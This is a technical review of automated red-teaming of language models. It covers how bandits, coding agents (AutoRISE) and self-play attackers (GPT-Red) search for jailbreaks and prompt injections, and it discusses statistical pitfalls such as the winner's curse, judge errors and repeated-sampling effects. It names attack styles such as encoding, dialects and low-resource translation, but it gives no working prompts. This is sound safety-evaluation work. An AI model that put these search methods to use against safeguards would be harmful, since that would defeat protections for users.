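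Ziakas and colleagues also propose using the bandit's choices to diagnose which styles work on a given model, but in their data these choices differed greatly between bandit algorithms. On GPT-4o, ε-greedy chose slang in 45.8% of attempts, while UCB chose it in 7.3%, making it one of UCB's least used styles. On GPT-3.5, ε-greedy chose uncommon dialects 71.3% of the time and UCB 10.3%. Once a bandit finds a style that works well enough, it tends to try the others less, so how often it picks a style is a poor estimate of how effective the style is. Estimating effectiveness requires enough tests of every style.

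### Attackers that develop new strategies

Bayesian Red Teaming, Adaptive Instruction Composition and Red-Bandit all choose from predefined texts, tactics or styles, although Bayesian Red Teaming can also change words. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) lets an AI coding agent rewrite the attack program. In each cycle, the agent reads the results, forms a hypothesis about why attacks succeeded or failed, and changes the code. The system then runs the new program for five minutes and keeps the change only if a combined score for success and variety improves. Three judge models vote on each response.

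Their ablation is the best direct evidence on fixed catalogues. It compared three levels of freedom on GPT-4.1, all starting from the same nine techniques and running for 30 cycles:

| What the agent could change | Best success rate | Average in cycles 18–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings only, such as the weight of each technique | 55% | 46% |
| Settings, and new techniques written as templates | 83% | 64% |
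| The whole program | 85% | 79% |

With numerical settings only, the agent soon found the few techniques that worked and made no further progress. It could change how often it used each technique but, unlike in the running example, could not combine two in one test. With full freedom, the agent wrote eight new attack generators, each merging two or more of the original techniques. Part of the gain therefore came from combinations, which a search over several attack components would have included from the start. The rest came from new material, such as 42 additional framings, and from changes in how the program matched attacks to topics. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, and it covers only one target.

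The case for new strategies is stronger on better-defended models. Gautam and colleagues ran 150 cycles against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, where the original techniques succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time. The agent then developed two new methods, which account for 97% of its successes. The best 200 attacks from this run succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, while none of the eight existing attack collections exceeded 1.4%.

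Both new methods belong to categories already on the starting list, namely encoded text and misleading examples. The original methods in those categories failed because of their implementation. A catalogue entry such as "encoding" therefore represents only one implementation, and a low score for it is weak evidence about the category as a whole.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI instead trained the attacker through self-play, in which an attacker and several defender models train against each other. The attacker earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and a defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Most of the work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the target reads, such as a web page or an email. GPT-Red can test a draft attack on the target, read the response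 and revise the draft before submitting it.

On scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red succeeded more often than human red-teamers and more often than GPT-5.5 with the same access to the target. In ten other tasks, the two models did about equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-Red kept finding attacks after GPT-5.5 stalled. GPT-Red also developed a style of attack that its developers had not seen before.

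Training an attacker can also reduce the variety of its attacks. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training against many defenders countered this because an attack that worked on one often failed on another. The exploiting search of Zymet and colleagues had the same problem, but the remedy was different.

Few testers could copy this approach. The training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. In some training settings, the attacker also received the target's token probabilities, which outside testers usually cannot get.

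### Fixed catalogues and open-ended search

A Gaussian process is most useful when tests are expensive. The two main AutoRISE runs cost $116 in total and found 837 successful attacks. At that price, a tester can run more tests, and choosing each one carefully saves little money. Careful choice saves more if each test is a long session with an AI agent that a person has to review. At $20 per session, 500 tests would cost $10,000, and the 10,000 trials of Adaptive Instruction Composition would cost $200,000.

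That argument is about the number of queries needed, and there is no direct evidence for small query budgets. Lee and colleagues used between 5,000 and 20,000 queries in their language-model experiments. They did not show that, within 500 tests, a Gaussian process beats a simple ranking or changing the first successful test one element at a time.

A fixed catalogue also helps a developer learn which components matter. With about 62 tests of each framing and a failure rate of 30%, the difference between two framings has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The tester can follow up on a suspected interaction with a two-by-two contrast. AutoRISE reports a success rate for each technique, but its agent changes several parts of the program over time and decides when to use each technique, so it is hard to attribute a change in the rate to one component. A catalogue also allows a developer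 to repeat the same tests on the next version of the model.

Bayesian optimisation over a fixed catalogue cannot find failures that lie outside it, whichever acquisition function it uses. On GPT-5.4, a Gaussian process over the nine original techniques would have correctly predicted that they rarely work. A developer could easily have taken that as evidence that the model was safe, although the successful configurations were outside the catalogue. When scores are low throughout a catalogue and vary little between components, there is reason to look for new material instead of spending the remaining budget on the old.

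*AutoODD* (2025) argues for pairing a language model that proposes new and realistic tests with a Gaussian process that tracks coverage and guides the search for failures. In the running example, a ninth framing would add 4,096 combinations. The tester could still use earlier tests to estimate the effects of language, topic, output format and conversation type. With an additive kernel, a few tests of the new framing would be enough to roughly predict the results of all 4,096. If the framing works only in one language, those predictions will be wrong, so the tester should try it in every language before relying on them.

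## What the results of an adaptive search measure

The share of tests that failed in a finished search depends as much on the search as on the target, so it is not the target's failure rate. To distinguish this share from the failure rate, let π(z) be a stated distribution over configurations. In the running example, π could make all 32,768 combinations equally likely and spread the two numerical settings evenly over their ranges.

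| Quantity | Definition | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the search's own tests that failed | average of y over the n tests | how productive this search was |
| Failure rate over π | average of f(z) when z is drawn from π | how often a configuration drawn this way fails |
| Worst configuration | largest value of f(z) | how often an attacker who knows it succeeds |

An adaptive search raises the share of failed tests by design, because it concentrates tests where failures seem likely. Suppose one target fails on 64 of the 32,768 combinations and another on 640. On each, a search happens to find its first failing combination after 200 tests, then gets failures in 80% of the remaining 300. Both searches record 240 failures in 500 tests, or 48%, although the targets' failure rates over π are 0.2% and 2%. Bayesian Red Teaming and Adaptive Instruction Composition likewise raised the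 share of failures without any change in the targets.

An attack's success rate at its best setting, which is the worst case for the model, can also be far above its average across settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested all 36 settings of an encoding attack on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. On Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 81% of requests, and the average across settings was 15.9%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 17% and 2.7%.

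### The luck in the best result

A search can also overstate the worst configuration. Suppose a tester runs 500 configurations ten times each, and every one of them has a true failure rate of 10%. The probability that a given configuration shows at least four failures in ten is 1.28%, so the probability that at least one of the 500 does is

$$1-(1-0.0128)^{500} \approx 99.8\%.$$

The leading configuration has a 56% probability of showing at least five failures and a 7% probability of showing at least six. Its observed failure rate averages 46%, more than four times the true rate, even though it is no different from the other configurations. With the running example's budget, the tester could run only 50 configurations ten times each. The leading configuration would still show at least three failures with probability 97% and at least four with probability 47%.

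This effect, often called the winner's curse, is much smaller when each candidate gets many tests. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied a leaderboard of 173 programming systems, each scored on 500 tasks. They estimated that the top score of 79.2%, shared by two systems, was about 0.9 percentage points too high. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

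A search that repeatedly tests on the same items inflates its final score more when there are few of them. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tests models that rewrite their own instructions and keep each change that scores better. The final score on the items used in the search exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points with 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Red-teaming has the same problem if every test draws on the same few harmful requests, since a configuration can score best because it suits those requests.

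The remedy is to test the leading configuration again and report only the new results. For noisy searches, *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization* (2021) recommends choosing the tested configuration with the highest posterior mean, then evaluating it again independently. The posterior mean is a better guide than the raw score because it pulls lucky results towards the average. If the tester's prior for each failure rate is a beta distribution with mean 10% and standard deviation 9 points, five failures in ten tests give an estimate of 30%. This is much closer to 10% than the raw 50% is, but still too high.

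How far the estimate moves depends on the prior and the kernel, and a wrong kernel can itself cause a winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts an excellent outcome for its top-ranked choice when the real outcome is zero, even though the model was fitted to randomly assigned data and checked by sample splitting. The additive model fitted to GPT-4o's rates also overestimated its top-ranked combination, but less severely. Fresh tests of the chosen configuration avoid this problem because they don't rely on the model.

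In the worked example, 50 fresh tests of the leader would produce about five failures, a rate of 10% with a standard error of 4 points. If the tester retests six leaders and again reports the highest rate, some of the bias returns, and the reported rate will be about 15% on average. The tester should therefore either name one leader before retesting or report all six results. If a configuration applies to many harmful requests, the fresh tests should also use new requests. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 unused items removed the average bias from a loop's reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

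### The search also finds the judge's mistakes

Retesting removes luck, but it leaves the judge's systematic errors in place. If a configuration has true failure rate α, the expected judged rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Suppose configuration A has a true rate of 20%, and on its responses the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. Its judged rate is 18.8%. Configuration B never causes a real failure, but its output format confuses the judge, which flags 30% of the harmless responses. A search that maximises the judged score will prefer B, and fifty fresh tests with the same judge will confirm the choice.

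Some evidence suggests that attacks benefit from such errors. The audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* included an attack that makes small random changes to a request and samples up to 10,000 responses, which gives the judge many chances to be wrong. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision (the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful). The evidence on attacks that optimise step by step is weaker. Human ratings of harm stayed largely flat as these attacks ran, but the judges' scores did not rise consistently either, so the attacks may have made little progress by either measure.

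Adding judges has limited benefit, because when all the other judges in the audit mislabelled a response, the remaining judge was usually wrong too. A tester therefore needs people to label a random sample of the flagged responses, and ideally some of the unflagged ones. With 50 flagged responses labelled, the standard error of the estimated precision is at most about 7 percentage points. The tester should sample the leading configurations separately, since an average over the whole search can hide a configuration like B. Using one judge to guide the search and another for the final evaluation also helps, to the extent that their errors differ.

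### Yes-or-no scores and unequal noise

The usual assumption of normal noise with constant variance doesn't suit yes-or-no scores, and it makes the selection effect worse. If most configurations fail about 10% of the time, the estimated noise variance will be near 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. But the configurations a search visits most are those that fail around half the time. Their noise variance is 0.25, so the model gives their scores nearly three times too much weight.

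The usual replacement is a Bernoulli likelihood. The Gaussian process now describes a hidden function g, which can take any value, and the failure probability is

$$P(y=1\mid z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g(z)}}.$$

The kernel still describes how the values of g at different configurations vary together. If the tester repeats a configuration, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution with that configuration's failure probability. The posterior distribution of g is no longer normal, so the two formulas for the posterior mean and variance don't apply. Programs usually approximate the posterior, for example with a normal distribution centred on the most probable g.

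Suppose g at some configuration has a prior mean corresponding to a 10% failure rate and a standard deviation of 1. After one failure, the most probable g corresponds to a 20% failure rate, and the approximate variance falls from 1 to 0.86. After one refusal, the most probable g corresponds to 9.2%, and the variance falls to 0.92. An expected refusal therefore changes the estimate and its variance very little. With normal noise, a failure and a refusal would reduce the variance equally.

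The Kriging believer method of building a batch relies on the variance being independent of the score. That no longer holds, so the program has to average over the two possible outcomes or accept an approximation.

The new likelihood does not correct for a kernel that excludes interactions. Effects now add on the log-odds scale, which keeps predictions between 0 and 1. For the logic-based method in Bengali on Llama 3.1 8B, the prediction falls from an impossible 122% to 98%, but the observed rate was 30.5%.

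Graded scores need a different solution, because their noise can vary with temperature, language or the judge's consistency. The tester can replace the single noise variance τ² with a separate value for each configuration, estimated from repeats and divided by the number of repeats. This is risky when the variance is estimated from only a few yes-or-no results. Ten refusals in a row have a sample variance of 0, so the model would treat the failure rate as exactly 0, although the results are compatible with a true rate of up to 26% at the 95% level. When Freenor and colleagues repeated their attacks, the success rates peaked near 0 but another group of attacks had much higher rates, which shows how much the noise can differ in practice.

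### Getting a failure rate from an adaptive search

The simplest way to estimate the failure rate over π is to set aside some tests, draw their configurations from π, and average only their results. The tester can still choose all the other tests adaptively. The 45 random tests suggested as a check on the kernel can also be used for this estimate. If 12 of the 45 fail, the estimated rate is 27%, with a standard error of 7 points. If none fail, the rate is below 6.4% with 95% confidence.

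Importance weighting can use the other tests too, provided the search chooses them at random with known probabilities. If the search picks configuration z at step t with probability qₜ(z), the estimate is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(z_t)}{q_t(z_t)}\,y_t.$$

If the search picks a configuration ten times as often as π would, that configuration's result gets a tenth of the weight. Each term has expected value Σ qₜ(z) · π(z)/qₜ(z) · f(z), where qₜ(z) cancels to leave the failure rate over π. The estimate is therefore unbiased even though qₜ depends on earlier results, as long as every configuration that π includes has some chance of being selected.

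Suppose the search has found that 1% of configurations fail 60% of the time, while the others fail 0.1% of the time. The overall failure rate is then 0.7%. With 100 random tests, the standard error is 0.83 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. If half the tests go to that 1% instead, and each group's failure rate is weighted by its share of configurations, the standard error falls to 0.45 points. Random testing would need about 340 tests to match that.

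In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), Berrada, Kossen and colleagues applied this idea to ordinary accuracy tests, with weights adapted to sampling without replacement. Their estimates typically had 25% to 50% less error than those from random sampling. Their error intervals were somewhat too narrow and contained the true value 88% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

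The method doesn't work with most of the acquisition functions in this report. Expected improvement and the upper confidence bound always pick the top candidate, so every other configuration has probability 0. If the tester adds a 10% chance of a random test at each step, the weights are valid, but each random test gets a weight of 10 and the search's own choices get almost no weight. The result is nearly the same as setting aside a random sample. Thompson sampling chooses at random, but its probabilities have no simple formula, so the program would have to estimate them from many draws.

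CoCaBO's bandit records its probabilities, and with η = 0.2 and eight values, no category's probability falls below 2.5%. But a combination of five categories at that minimum would have a weight of 3,125, so a single failure there could dominate the estimate. *Generative Active Testing* (2026) reports this problem in a two-stage sampling scheme, where very small selection probabilities made the unbiased estimate inaccurate. CoCaBO also chooses the numerical settings by maximisation, so the weighted average describes random categories at settings tuned to cause failures. A survey, *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), advises researchers to record every selection, check coverage and state how they calculate the final score.

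Other methods estimate how often a single input produces a rare response. Liu and colleagues use a sampler that keeps redirecting computation towards promising partial responses. It tracks how much probability each one represents, and they prove that this makes its estimate unbiased. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead samples from a version of the model steered towards bad behaviour and reweights the results. Steering requires access to the target's internal activations, which most outside testers don't have.

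### Comparing success rates between studies

An attack success rate is the share of a stated set of tests in which the attack succeeds, and studies define that set differently. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable only if the quantities they estimate can be meaningfully compared and both estimates are accurate.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first attack sampled 392 responses per request and succeeded if the best one passed, while the second sampled only one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. To test the effect of repetition alone, the researchers sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response passed for 83% of the requests.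 In an earlier study that used a different judge, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% on the same model.

The judge can make measured success rates differ between targets even when the number of attempts is equal. In a constructed example, two targets both have a true failure rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The expected measured success rates are 60% and 46% because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the two targets.

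Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the scoring method changes an attack's success rate. They ran eight attack methods on three open models with 50 requests and scored the results in three ways: a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a language model following detailed scoring instructions. Translating requests into low-resource languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the phrase search, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the language model. This attack ranked first of the eight under the phrase search and the classifier, and last under the language model. Of the 50 responses they looked at from one target, 31 only translated the request back into English.

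Changing the number of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna-7B, an attack that rewrites the request led a fictional-scenario attack by 64% to 32%. When the fictional-scenario attack got five responses instead of one, and the rewriting attack got one search instead of five parallel ones, the rewriting attack trailed by 16% to 66%. This also changed how the rewriting attack searches, so the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues ran each full experiment once and do not claim statistical significance, but a 93-point difference between judges is hard to attribute to chance.

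Maple and colleagues propose reporting the best and average success rates over all tested settings, along with the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded. That share was 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, far above the best single setting's 17%. They take the gap as a sign that different settings succeed on different requests. But the gap also grows with the number of attempts. At the average rate of 2.7%, 36 independent attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would add false successes on up to 30% of requests over 36 attempts. The comparison needs a baseline in which the unmodified request also gets 36 attempts.

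The success rate of an adaptive search is even harder to compare, because the search selects which tests are averaged. A tester can compare two targets by running the same random sample of configurations on both, with the same number of attempts and a judge whose error rates the tester has measured on each target.

### When the search finds nothing

Suppose all 500 tests in the running example end in refusals. If the tester drew them at random from π, the judged failure rate over π is below 0.6% with 95% confidence. That bound does not apply if an adaptive search chose the tests. In that case, only the tests set aside at random can be used to calculate a bound, and with 45 of them the upper limit is 6.4%. If the judge misses a fifth of real failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate rises to 8%.

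Even at the 0.6% bound on the failure rate, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect of repeated attempts on Llama 2 7B. According to the language-model judge, none of the 50 unmodified requests succeeded with one response each, but half succeeded with 100 responses each. When Nguyen and colleagues read the responses informally themselves, they put that share at about 42%.

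A bound on the average failure rate gives little information about the worst configuration. The 500 tests cover at most 1.5% of the combinations, and a configuration that fails 10% of the time has a 90% chance of passing a single test. If one combination of framing, language and output format fails 10% of the time and no other combination ever fails, 500 random tests have a 91% chance of finding no failures.

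The Gaussian process can predict low rates for the untested combinations, but the confidence of those predictions comes from the kernel. With the overlap kernel, for example, the model's uncertainty can become very low for combinations that nobody has tested. This low uncertainty follows from the assumption that components don't interact, so a tester who reports it as a finding is presenting an assumption as a result.

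Simulation can show what the search was capable of finding, without calling the target. The tester writes a simulated target that fails at a chosen rate, and only on a chosen pair or triple of values, then runs the search on it many times with the same kernel, batch rule and budget. If the search finds a planted pair in 95% of runs and a planted triple in 30%, finding nothing on the real target is good evidence against such pairs and weak evidence against such triples. The simulation should include the long run of refusals that a real search starts with, because the kernel's parameters depend on it.

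A null result also applies only to the framings, encodings and formats the tester wrote, and only to the version of the target they queried.
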